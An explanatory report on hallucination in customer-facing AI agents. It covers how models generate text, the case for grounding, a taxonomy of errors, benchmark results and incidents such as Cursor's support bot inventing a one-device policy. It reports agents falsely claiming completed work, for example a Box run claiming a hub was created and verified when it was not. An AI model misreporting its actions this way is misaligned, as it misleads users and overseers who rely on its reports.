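# Hallucination in business AI agents and the case against deploying raw foundation models

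## Foundation models, business agents and the case against raw deployment

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained on broad data and usable for many purposes. This report is about large language models, the foundation models that take in and produce text. Companies use them to answer customers' questions, look up orders and issue refunds. The models sometimes hallucinate, which means they state as fact something plausible that is false or unsupported by the sources they were given. Many people who build software for companies conclude that a business should never put a general-purpose model in front of customers without first organizing its own documents and connecting the model to them. The strength of this argument depends partly on how the models produce text.

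### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks a token from this distribution, usually one of the more probable ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 200 tokens takes about 200 rounds. The model doesn't search a database or check the text against the world in any of these rounds. Any fact in the reply comes from either the input text or the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

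Pretraining does most of the adjusting. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, describe the usual recipe. Developers gather a very large body of text, much of it web pages, along with textbooks, academic papers and code. They then adjust the parameters so that the model gives each actual next token as high a probability as possible. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training maximises the sum, over all positions t, of

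log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is the log-probability of each token given everything before it. The target is simple, but hitting it takes more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a page that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue that page well, a model needs something that amounts to the method of long multiplication.

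This stage produces a base model, which continues text. When the text is a question, the continuation may be something other than an answer. Chan and colleagues point out that good textbooks deliberately print wrong answers to explain the mistake. A base model given a multiple-choice question may continue with a wrong option and a paragraph on why it is wrong, because a textbook could plausibly continue that way.

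Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers collect pairs of instructions and good responses, put special markers between the two, and train the model to predict only the response. In preference tuning, each instruction comes with a preferred and a rejected response, and training widens the gap between their log-probabilities. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model, describes the full sequence. The base model goes through pretraining, "midtraining" (further training on a smaller, better selection of text) and an extension to longer documents. Developers then turn that base model into two assistants, each through fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

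After this training, the model still predicts the next token, but different kinds of tokens are now probable. According to Marks and colleagues, developers reinforce helpful and accurate responses and discourage inaccurate ones. Chan and colleagues argue that this makes it fair to judge an assistant by whether its answers are correct, a test that makes little sense for a base model.

Neither stage reliably supplies a particular shop's returns policy. The pretraining text may not include the shop's website, and if it does, the copy will be whatever version was online when the text was collected.

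### From a model to a business agent

A business agent is a system built around a language model that talks to customers or staff and can operate a company's software. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent as a model plus everything around it that lets it act as well as respond. Engineers often call the surrounding software a harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) lists its parts as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails.

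When a customer sends a message, the harness combines the company's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), any relevant documents, descriptions of the available tools, and the conversation so far into one long text. It has to resend all of this at every turn because the interface to the model keeps no memory between calls. The model then outputs either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "look up order 5512". The model has no direct access to the order database, so the harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a reply for the customer.

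Under this design, if a company fact, such as a policy, is not in that long text and the model's tools cannot fetch it, the only source left is the model's parameters. The model can also write "I have refunded your order" without issuing a refund, which happens only if the model also emits the tool call and the harness carries it out. This is useful to the company because ordinary software can intervene between the call and its execution. Anthropic suggests that developers give hard-to-reverse actions dedicated tools, so that the harness can hold them until a user confirms.

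### What people mean by a "raw" model

Sellers of customer-service software often use the word "raw". IrisAgent's *LLM for Customer Support*, for instance, offers an architecture that turns a "raw large language model" into a "production-safe" support agent. The word can mean at least three things.

Strictly speaking, a raw model is a base model. Hardly anyone would deploy one to customers, although it can roughly imitate an assistant. Marks and colleagues note that developers used to make rudimentary assistants from base models by formatting the input as a dialogue, in one case beginning with fourteen sample conversations.

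More often people mean a post-trained assistant that a company has deployed with only a few lines of instruction ("You are a friendly support agent for our shop"). The company has supplied no documents, has not tested the assistant on the kinds of cases the business handles, and has no check on the replies it sends.

Sometimes they mean a model that does have tools, and can look up and change records, but that nobody has tested in the field where it will work. The "generic LLM agents" in Salesforce's *Why Generic LLM Agents Fall Short in Enterprise Environments* come close to this. They had a standard agent framework but no context from company data, and they completed about 58% of single-exchange tasks and 35% of longer ones on CRMArena-Pro, Salesforce's own benchmark.

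Unless stated otherwise, raw deployment in this reference means deploying a post-trained model with a short instruction, no company documents, no domain tests and no output checks. The definition is specific because evidence about one kind of "raw" deployment does not carry over to another. Chan and colleagues warn against assuming that findings about base models hold for post-trained ones. An agent with tools can also fail a task without inventing facts, for example by never asking the customer for the order number.

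### A customer with headphones

In a hypothetical case, a retailer accepts returns within 30 days of purchase, but within 14 days for electronics. A customer writes that she bought headphones 20 days ago and asks whether she can return them.

The right answer is no, because headphones are electronics and 20 days is past the 14-day limit for electronics. Anyone who has only the general 30-day rule will wrongly answer yes.

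Suppose the retailer has deployed a raw model. It could output "Yes, you have 30 days", because 30 days is a common return period and a friendly support agent would write that kind of sentence. That answer matches half of the real policy. The model could instead output that it does not have the shop's returns policy and pass the customer to a colleague, which would be unhelpful but not false. It could give the correct "no" for the correct reason only by luck.

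Supplying documents does not by itself prevent wrong answers. If the harness supplies the general returns page and the exception for electronics is on another page, the customer gets the same wrong "yes", now with a source attached. If the agent also has a refund tool, it can issue a refund that the policy does not allow.

Policies also change. In early 2024 the founders of Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, gave an example in Semafor's *The company using AI to change customer service*. They argued that a shop that wants to extend its returns period past New Year would need about three weeks and $100,000 to train the change into its own model. A shop whose agent retrieves the policy can make the change much faster. The figures are offhand and come from a company that sells agents, but editing a page does take less time and money than retraining a model.

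### The argument in four premises

People put the case against raw deployment in many ways. Most versions reduce to this:

1. A model without the company's facts will sometimes invent them.
2. Customers act on what the model tells them, and the company bears the cost.
3. Better general models alone will not make this rare enough.
4. Grounding and curation will.

Therefore raw deployment is unsafe.

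Grounding means giving the model relevant sources or live data and requiring it to base its answer on them. Curation means selecting, correcting, updating and testing the documents, examples and rules that the agent uses.

The conclusion follows from the first three premises alone. Premise 4 turns the warning into advice, and vendors use it to sell software. If premise 4 were false, a grounded agent would be unsafe too, and the sensible course would be to keep language models away from customers altogether.

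AI21's *Why Grounding is (Still) the Bedrock of Enterprise AI* offers a version of premise 1. The company argues that however well a language model can write about supply chains in general, "it knows nothing about your supply chain". This is hard to dispute where the facts are private. But premise 1 requires the model to invent facts, not just lack them. If a model always admitted it didn't know, premise 1 would be false, even though the model would be useless on the headphones question.

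For premise 2, Parloa's *What are AI hallucinations in customer service?* argues that a wrong statement about policy becomes a representation by the company, and that the damage grows with the agent's authority to issue refunds or change records. Salesforce's *Less Hallucinations, More Trust* lists the harms as lost trust, damaged customer relationships and possible financial or compliance problems.

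The proponents make their boldest claims for premise 3. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) say that waiting for a model that does not hallucinate is the wrong target, because "no amount of scale removes the possibility" of unsupported text. Richpanel, a vendor, goes further, asserting that a worse model with a good architecture beats a better model with a bad one "every time". Neither statement quite establishes the premise, which is about how often errors happen. An error that remains possible could happen once in ten conversations or once in a million. The insurance example from Răduță and colleagues does not help here, because they state that its numbers are illustrative.

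Premise 4 has a strong and a weaker form. Contextual AI, another vendor, takes the strong form, describing giving the model the information it needs as the "only reliable way" to reduce hallucination in companies. *Position* (2026), a paper against using language models for every enterprise task, takes the weaker one. It recommends building in retrieval early, arguing that a model of limited size cannot reliably hold everything a task requires in its parameters, and that good retrieval lets a smaller model do the work. In Turner's *Enterprise AI's Missing Foundation* (2026), Rob Hanna, the chief executive of the documentation firm Precision Content, supports the curation half of the premise, tracing failures of enterprise AI to ungoverned documents rather than weak models. Even AI21 concedes that a model may ignore the passages it receives and rely on what it learned in training, so "grounding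 will" needs support beyond the availability of the right page.

### Who makes the argument, and who disagrees

Most of these proponents sell the kind of product they recommend. AI21's argument for grounding ends by promoting its Jamba models, and Răduță and his co-authors work for FlowX.AI, which offers the kind of layered system they recommend. Salesforce, which sells the agent platform Agentforce, has made the argument most forcefully. Its product chief, David Schmaier, calls a language model "necessary but insufficient" in Computer Weekly's *Salesforce execs at TDX 25*, and the headline of TechRadar's *You can't just take an LLM and throw it at a problem* quotes its engineering chief. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025) adds that businesses "cannot hallucinate a financial transaction".

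When it launched Frontier, its platform for company agents, OpenAI (2026) wrote that what slows companies down "isn't model intelligence" but how they build and run their agents, and that many agent applications fail because they lack context. OpenAI has some reason not to say this, since it sells models, but it was also selling a platform that provides the context.

A seller's commercial interest does not make its claims false, but it does affect which alternatives it presents. Salesforce's executives often contrast their platform with "DIY" AI, and Computer Weekly compared that contrast with the results of a late-2024 survey of 832 professionals. In the survey, 84% agreed that it was important to bring their own company's data into the models, and 58% of organisations planned to retrain their own staff, which suggests that many intended to do the work in-house. Evidence against raw deployment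 is therefore not evidence for buying a platform, since a retailer can connect a model to its own returns policy without buying a platform or deploying the model raw.

Salesforce's most useful contribution may be an account of its own mistake. *The “Intern” in the Machine* reports that the company gave its service agent a broad mandate to be helpful, and the agent began recommending competitors' software to Salesforce customers. Staff then banned any mention of other companies' products, which left the agent useless to customers who wanted to connect tools they already owned. Staff finally fixed the problem by watching live conversations and rewording the instruction, telling the agent to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. The episode illustrates the risk of loose instructions, but it is weaker support for premise 4, since recommending a competitor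 need not involve any falsehood and better wording was enough to correct the behavior.

Massow (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson for the AI Stack*, takes the opposing view, arguing that long prompts, retrieval pipelines and hard-coded rules suited models that were right about 85% of the time but become a hindrance as models improve. Anthropic, which also sells models, reports having to remove a workaround once the next version of Claude no longer needed it. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) quotes the management scholar Ethan Mollick's suggestion that agents trained on examples of good results may not need a company's processes in writing at all.

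## What counts as a hallucination in a customer-facing agent

Premise 1 of the case against raw deployment is that a model without the company's facts will sometimes invent them. Testing this premise requires telling an invention from an answer that is wrong for another reason, which customers usually can't do. Someone who gets a wrong answer about returns doesn't know whether the model made up a policy, relied on last year's returns page or miscounted the days. The company needs to know which error occurred because each has a different fix.

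### Truth and support

A hallucination is a plausible output, presented as fact, that is false or unsupported by the model's sources. This excludes gibberish and guesses that the agent labels as guesses. The sources are all the text that the harness sends to the model, including the conversation. An output is supported if it follows from those sources plus ordinary background knowledge. For example, an agent can apply a returns policy for electronics to headphones even if the policy doesn't say that headphones are electronics.

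This definition has two tests, whether an answer is true and whether it is supported, and an answer can pass one and fail the other. In the headphones case, where the 30-day rule is on one page and the 14-day exception is on another, the tests give four combinations of results.

| Pages the model received | Agent's answer | True? | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | "No, the limit for electronics is 14 days." | Yes | Yes |
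| General page only | "No, the limit for electronics is 14 days." | Yes | No |
| General page only | "Yes, you have 30 days." | No | Yes |
| Both | "Yes, you have 60 days." | No | No |

If the model had only the general page, "no" is a lucky guess, because the same model could give the same answer for a shop whose limit is 21 days. The customer has no reason to complain, but a company that counts the answer as a success will overestimate its agent. The answer "Yes, you have 30 days" is false but faithful to the only page the model had.

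Read literally, the "or" in the definition makes both of these answers hallucinations. This works if the only concern is how often something goes wrong. A narrower rule works better for finding the cause. If the model had sources on the matter, an answer is a hallucination when those sources don't support it, and if it had none, an answer is a hallucination when it is false. Under this rule, the lucky "no" is a hallucination and the misinformed "yes" is not. The rule is a little lenient on raw models, since a model with no sources can guess correctly without the answer counting as a hallucination.

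Researchers also divide unsupported outputs into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the sources. "Yes, you have 60 days" is intrinsic because both pages give a shorter limit. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that the sources neither confirm nor contradict, so it may be true. If the agent adds that the shop will email a prepaid return label, and neither page mentions labels, that claim is extrinsic.

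A checker can catch the 60 days by finding one sentence that conflicts with it, but to catch the label, the checker has to confirm that nothing in the supplied pages supports it. A raw model has no company documents to contradict, so what it invents about the company is nearly always extrinsic.

### Wrong answers with other causes

Suppose the retailer cut its limit for electronics from 30 days to 14 in March, and nobody edited the page. An agent that outputs "30 days" in April is wrong, and the mistake costs as much as an invented policy would. But the agent has reproduced its source accurately. A better model would give the same answer, so the fix is to edit the page.

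An agent can also misapply the right rule. It might correctly give the limit for electronics as 14 days and then treat 20 days as within the limit. Software that compares answers with documents should flag this conclusion as unsupported, even though the model drew a bad inference from a real fact rather than making one up.

Researchers disagree about whether errors in reasoning count as hallucinations. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), a test of agents on office software, uses the word only for invented information that an agent asserts as true, and classes failures of logic separately. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of agents' logs, labels a run as hallucinated whenever it ends in a plausible answer that differs from the correct one, so mistakes in arithmetic count. Of its 443 hallucinated runs, 118 are "reasoning hallucinations", the largest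 of its five groups.

The stricter usage suits the argument about grounding better, because a document can supply a missing fact but can't prevent a subtraction error. But it is hard to apply when the whole reply is "Yes, you can return them". A reader would need the agent's log to tell whether the agent made up a rule or misapplied a real one, and sometimes even the log isn't enough.

Customers can also give the agent false information. For example, a customer writes that a staff member promised her 60 days, and the agent confirms the 60 days and refunds her. The agent should have checked her claim against the policy or the notes on her account, but it didn't invent the claim. It would have invented something if it had added "I can see my colleague's note" when the account had no such note. Liu and colleagues again use the broader sense. Their "human-interaction hallucinations", 73 of the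 443, are runs in which a user's incorrect message led the agent to a wrong answer.

A false statement is deceptive only if the speaker has the truth available and makes the statement in order to mislead, and the wording of one reply is rarely enough to show that. But people can deceive customers through an agent. A company that gives its bot a human name and doesn't disclose that it is software misleads its customers even if every answer is correct.

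### Hallucination or confabulation

Some people prefer "confabulation", which psychologists use for filling gaps in memory with made-up material without intending to deceive. It arguably fits better than "hallucination", which for humans means perceiving something that isn't there.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) distinguishes hallucination from confabulation. It calls a false output, such as a made-up citation or a wrong number, a hallucination. It uses confabulation for cases where a system lacks the answer and makes up a plausible one, stated as confidently as a real policy.

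This distinction is hard to maintain, because a made-up citation also fills a gap. PYMNTS itself discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot invented a fare policy, under a heading about "hallucinations". Researchers and vendors mostly use "hallucination" for all of these cases, and a company gains little by using another term, as long as it specifies which errors it counts.

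### The forms that hallucination takes in agents

An agent sends text to customers and requests to software, and it can invent things in both. Agent-Diff, by Pysklo and colleagues, tests the software side. It gave nine models 224 tasks, such as creating a channel or rescheduling an event, in replicas of four workplace services (Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar). The agents wrote code that called the services directly, and the researchers compared each service's database before and after the run. A run passed only if every required change had happened and nothing else had changed, so an agent could not pass just by claiming to have finished.

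The researchers then had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read the logs of 4,032 runs and mark 31 types of error. Under its instructions, an agent hallucinates only when it asserts invented information as known truth. Losing track of an earlier action counts as forgetting, and picking a default value without looking it up counts as guessing.

Five forms matter most in customer service. The examples in this table are hypothetical:

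| Form | Category in Pysklo and colleagues | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Invented policy | Context hallucination | "Opened headphones carry a 15% restocking fee." No document mentions a fee. |
| Invented product feature | Context hallucination | "These headphones are waterproof." The product page has nothing about water. |
| Invented tool-call parameter | Parameter hallucination | The customer gave no order number, and the agent requests a refund for order 5512. |
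| Invented capability | Capability hallucination | "I'll have a courier collect them tomorrow." The agent has no tool that books couriers. |
| False report of an action | Action or outcome hallucination | "I have refunded your order." The log contains no refund call, or the call failed. |

The agents in this test did not answer customers, so the scheme has no separate category for invented policies and features. They fit best under context hallucination, which covers information that appears nowhere in the instructions, the log or the services' responses. Among false reports, the scheme distinguishes claims about actions that never took place from claims that a task is complete when the evidence shows otherwise.

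In one of the Slack runs, the agent, Gemini 3 Flash, invented a parameter. It opened a direct message and received the channel's identifier, DUPUX56JRI2, but two steps later it used D01L06A7W3N instead. The Slack replica returned an error because no such channel existed. An invented order number in a shop could be worse, because it might match another customer's order, and the refund would then go through.

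In a Linear run, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b came closer to guessing. It had to give an issue high priority and first entered "HIGH", which the service rejected because it required a whole number. The agent tried to look up the permitted values, got nothing back and entered 3, but the correct value was 2. It tried a value without any basis, which is a different fault from asserting that 3 means high.

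The most instructive run combined an invented capability with a false report. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to create a "hub" in Box, a shared collection of content, and add the evaluation files from a folder. Box had introduced the interface for hubs in July 2025, after most of the models' training data ended. Without documentation, the agent found the folder and its eight files, then tried to add them to a "collection", a different Box feature, which it had neither created nor checked for. The service returned empty values. The agent looked again and found only a collection named "Favorites". It then reported that it had created the hub, added eight files and verified the result. It had done none of this and scored 0 out of 8. With the relevant documentation in its instructions, the same model scored 8 out of 8 and checked the hub's contents at the end.

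The categories describe what happened in the log, and the user may not notice any difference between them. In a Calendar run, gpt-oss-120b planned to delete an old calendar, never sent the request, and then reported all tasks complete. Pysklo and colleagues present this as a reasoning failure because the agent overlooked a step in its own plan, but the person who asked for the deletion would still have received a false report.

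The judging model detected hallucinations in 36.8% of the runs it could usefully label. The rate ranged from 12.3% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 61.7% for Llama 4 Scout. Relevant documentation lowered the rate by 21.2 percentage points. The overall figure is probably too low by the researchers' own definition of hallucination, because it leaves out invented parameters, which they merged with other parameter errors (43.3% of runs).

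The 36.8% figure doesn't measure how often a customer-service agent misinforms people. The tasks were office work, a single model did the labelling, and a fabrication in the middle of a run doesn't always reach the user. The agents were also mostly cheap or open-weight models from 2025, far behind the best ones now available.

### Finding the step where a hallucination began

A wrong answer in a company's logs may come from an error several steps earlier in the run. In one example from Liu and colleagues, an agent mislabels three regions in its first step, passes the mistake to a Python tool and ends with a wrong answer. Someone who inspected only the tool call would miss the original error.

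Liu and colleagues define the responsible step by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let y(τ) be the final answer of a run τ, and y* the correct answer. Replace step t with a correct version, let the agent continue from there, and call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. Step t is responsible if

y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y*

which means that the original run failed and correcting this one step would have rescued it. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts.

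The researchers collected 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, with an average of 7.6 steps per run. The questions covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, general assistance and tool use. The errors in the 443 hallucinated runs fall into five categories (planning, retrieval, reasoning, human interaction and tool use), which divide into 14 finer types. Ten annotators with graduate training labelled the runs, starting from drafts by language models. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a run was hallucinated, but only 77.9% of the time on which step was responsible.

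Thirteen models then had to do the same job from the complete log. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding the right step in 41.1% of the runs that contained a hallucination, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. The eight open-weight models averaged 10.9%. GPT-5 was the best at judging whether a run contained a hallucination, but found the responsible step only 32.7% of the time. When the researchers showed it the log one step at a time and asked after each step whether anything had gone wrong, its accuracy rose to 42.7%, but it used more than three times as many tokens.

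Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate. They include missing calls, wrong arguments, unnecessary calls and calls that conflict because they run at the same time. The five commercial models located 11.6% of them on average, not far above the 7.2% for random guessing, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, located 19.4%. Yet human annotators agreed on the responsible step 85.4% of the time, more often than for any other type of error. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have trouble tracking the state of an outside system through a series of actions and results. Accuracy also fell on longer runs, from an average of 29.9% across three models on runs of up to five steps to 11.4% on runs of eleven or more.

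These numbers come from runs chosen to be difficult. The researchers removed runs that had visibly failed, had only one or two steps, or received identical verdicts from four language models. Two of those models were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the test leaves out many cases they would have found easy. Newer models may also do better. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a second model can give a reliable diagnosis from its logs, least of all for tool calls, where an agent can do the most damage.

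### How errors add up over several steps

To handle one return, an agent might identify the customer, find the order, retrieve the policy, classify the product, count the days, check the payment method, issue the refund, update the account, send a receipt and write a reply. That is ten steps. If each succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent of one another, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. For ten steps at 98%:

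0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one in five ten-step returns would contain an error. With twenty steps, 67% of returns would be error-free. To get all ten steps right 98% of the time, the agent would need to be about 99.8% reliable at each step.

Independence means that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. In practice, errors often cluster. Suppose one customer in fifty writes so confusingly that the agent gets every step wrong, while it serves the other 49 perfectly. Each step is still 98% reliable, but 98% of returns go through without an error. At the opposite extreme, no two errors occur in the same return, so with ten steps and a 2% error rate at each, 20% of returns contain an error and 80% succeed. Whatever the pattern, the true figure lies between 80% and 98%, and assuming independence puts it near the bottom of that range.

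Errors cluster partly because early ones cause later ones. If the agent picks the wrong order at step two, it will probably refund the wrong amount at step seven and send a false receipt at step nine. These later errors make the failure larger and harder to trace, but they don't reduce the share of flawless runs, because the run had already failed at step two.

Agents can also recover from some errors. When Pysklo and colleagues gave agents documentation, 54.8% of the runs with an execution error, such as code that crashed, still passed. The agents could read the error message and try again. If an agent repaired half of its errors, the effective failure rate per step would drop from 2% to 1%, and ten steps would succeed about 90% of the time. But recovery depends on something signalling the error. Slack's replica rejected the invented channel, but a chat window will display a sentence about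 restocking fees whether or not it is true. Agents that skipped part of the task never recovered, with or without documentation.

The calculation can also be too optimistic, because a reliability of 98% measured on short tests may not hold late in a long conversation. If the first five steps are 98% reliable and the last five only 95%, the agent completes all ten about 70% of the time.

### "Sam" and the one-device rule

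The best-known invented policy that never reached a court dates from April 2025. The startup Anysphere sells Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. That month, Cursor began logging some users out when they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email signed "Sam". According to eWeek, the email said that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the email as calling the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy.

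There was no such policy, and Sam was a bot. The user posted about the exchange on Reddit and Hacker News, where other programmers, many of whom work on several machines every day, took the email as official confirmation of the change. dev.ua reports that several said they were cancelling their subscriptions, and that a company representative corrected the claim on Reddit three hours later. Co-founder Michael Truell apologized, confirmed that customers could use Cursor on multiple machines, and blamed an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot".

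The logouts were real, and Truell wrote that Anysphere was investigating whether a change it had made to improve the security of login sessions had caused them. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register's report, says the apparent cause was a race condition (a bug whose effect depends on which of two operations finishes first) that created unwanted extra sessions on slow connections. Anysphere fixed the bug, refunded the developer who had raised the issue and began labelling AI-written support emails.

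It is unclear how much business was lost as a result. Goldman writes of "a wave of cancellations" but cites only reports of users leaving, and eWeek reports that some only threatened to leave. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* also describes the cancellations as reported, and none of these accounts gives a number.

The reply was false. It is harder to tell whether the bot's sources supported it, because Truell hasn't said publicly which documents the bot could consult. The policy was an extrinsic hallucination if those documents didn't mention devices, and an intrinsic one if a page allowed several machines. An outdated page could in theory have contained such a rule, but the statement "we have no such policy" and the company's description of the error make that unlikely. As for deception, the AI Incident Database lists the incident as unintentional, though software assigned that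 label.

The case shows that an agent invented a policy, but not that the agent was a raw model, although people often cite it as a warning against deploying raw models. Better documents might not have been enough to prevent the problem. A page on multi-device use could have prevented the invented rule, but no page could have explained the logouts, because Anysphere didn't yet know their cause. The agent's best available reply was that it didn't know and would pass the question to a person. The invented policy also presented a real bug as a feature, which gave users a reason to stop reporting it.

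Labelling the emails addressed a separate complaint. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, wrote that users hate "being tricked by a machine posing as a human", and the name "Sam" left the emails open to that criticism. A label lets customers treat a reply with more caution, but it doesn't make the reply more accurate.

### Other incidents, by the same definitions

The press uses "hallucination" for many kinds of chatbot failure. In January 2025, a chatbot for the bank Virgin Money reprimanded a customer for using the word "Virgin" and threatened to end the chat. CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* calls this a hallucination, although the bot invented neither a fact nor a policy. Most likely it misapplied a reasonable rule against offensive language to the bank's own name. Giving it more documents about Virgin Money's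 products probably wouldn't have helped.

New York City's chatbot for businesses, which Fortune (2024) covered, is a less certain case. It told businesses to do things that would break the law, so its answers were clearly false. The same is true of the bad tax advice for which TurboTax's and H&R Block's chatbots were criticized. Whether these were hallucinations in the narrower sense depends on the text the models were given, because a chatbot that contradicts a correct summary of the law has a different problem from one that repeats an incorrect summary.

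A 2026 case from Australia involved a general assistant, not a company's own agent. The safety regulator SafeWork NSW had seized $80,000 worth of imported fireworks from Inland Fireworks. According to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address*, the business asked ChatGPT how to apply to the New South Wales Industrial Relations Commission for a review, and ChatGPT supplied an email address that didn't exist. The business sent its application there a day before the deadline, and the commissioner refused to treat the application as valid or allow more time. Inland Fireworks will lose the fireworks and faces an estimated bill of more than $100,000 to destroy them.

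The address, like the made-up Slack channel, is a specific identifier in the right format that corresponds to nothing. In the Slack test, the software returned an error immediately and the agent could have tried again, whereas Inland Fireworks had one day left.

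## Why training on text produces false statements

The email address that ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks was correctly formatted but wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) traces this kind of error to pretraining. A model can learn the format of email addresses from examples, but it can't work out from the format which address a particular commission uses. If it hasn't learned that address, it can only produce one that looks plausible.

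Web pages contain many errors, which models can learn, but a well-trained base model should be expected to produce falsehoods even if every training text is true. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, prove this result. A few models never state a falsehood, such as one that always outputs "I don't know" or one that only repeats true training texts word for word. But pretraining trains a model to match the probability of each text in the training distribution (the source from which the training examples come), and both of these models do that badly.

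### The Is-It-Valid problem

The proof connects writing text to the simpler task of judging it. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts, excluding gibberish, into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. For each item in a test, they draw with 50% probability from the training distribution, which they assume contains only valid texts. Otherwise, they draw from E, with every error equally likely. The task, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem, is to label each item as valid or as an error.

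A language model can do this task without any extra training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. Kalai and colleagues label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and label it an error otherwise. They prove that for any base model

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols mean the following:

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it generates text.
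- err_iiv is the share of items in the Is-It-Valid test that the model mislabels.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is the gap |p̂(A) − p(A)|. A is the set of texts that the model labels valid, p̂(A) is the total probability that the model gives them, and p(A) is their total probability in the training distribution.

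The factor of 2 comes from the coin toss. If the model mislabels an error as valid, it must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

Suppose the valid texts that the model mislabels as errors make up a share b of the training distribution, and therefore b/2 of the test. If δ is close to zero, the model also puts about b of its own output on texts at or below the threshold. Very little of that output can be valid, because it includes at most |V| valid texts, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. The rest of that output is errors.

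Birthdays make a good example because they follow no pattern. When there are questions to answer, the bound keeps its form, but it uses the largest number of valid responses to any question and the smallest number of errors. If the answer must be a day and a month, there are 364 wrong dates (ignoring leap years) and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose the model mislabels 10% of the test:

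err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − δ ≈ 0.195 − δ

So about one response in five would be false if δ is near zero. One would expect a 10% misclassification rate if the training text lacked the birthdays of 20% of the people in question. For each of these people, a well-fitted model that always gives a date would assign every date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model would reject every date, including the right one. It would therefore mislabel half of the test items about these people, or 10% of all test items.

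### Why δ is small after pretraining

The gap δ is a weak measure of calibration because it compares the model with the training distribution at only one threshold. A model that gave all plausible texts the same probability would have δ = 0 without having learned anything. Kalai and colleagues compare the weakest form of calibration to that of a weather forecaster whose average prediction matches how often it rains, even if the forecasts for individual days are useless.

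Pretraining makes δ small because a gap of this kind is easy to remove. Suppose the model gives the texts above the threshold a total probability of 70%, but they make up only 60% of the training distribution. Scaling their probabilities down by one common factor, and the rest up, would raise the average log-probability of the training text. Pretraining maximises that average, so the model hasn't reached an optimum while this adjustment would still help. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss with respect to this scaling factor, so it should be close to zero in any model flexible enough to make the adjustment. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

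The same term explains why the bound allows the model that always outputs "I don't know" to make no errors. Suppose 90% of the training examples answer the question and 10% abstain. The abstaining model rejects every correct answer, so err_iiv is 45% and twice that is 90%. But it always abstains, while only 10% of the training examples do, so δ is also 90% and the bound drops below zero. Pretraining would, however, push this model towards answering.

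### Facts that appear once

Applying the bound to real training text requires knowing how many facts the text leaves out. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, ignoring abstentions, divided by the number of training examples N.

Alan Turing devised the Good-Turing estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. It takes the share of examples that have appeared only once as the probability that the next example will be new. This works because if we remove an example at random and treat it as the next to arrive, it will look new if and only if it had appeared once.

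If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, then about 20% of the birthdays that the same source would go on to mention are missing from the data. The model has no basis for choosing a date for these people, as in the worked example, so it should give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. In the proof, the unavoidable errors fall on facts that never appeared, so a model could memorise every fact that appeared once and still make these errors.

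The word "about" covers a correction for sample size, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. The theorem subtracts this correction, 2/364 and δ from the singleton rate, and the resulting bound holds with 99% probability. With a billion examples, the correction is half a percentage point, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least 18.9% minus δ. With a million examples, the correction is almost 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7% minus δ. The bound is close to the best possible for large N, because Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate.

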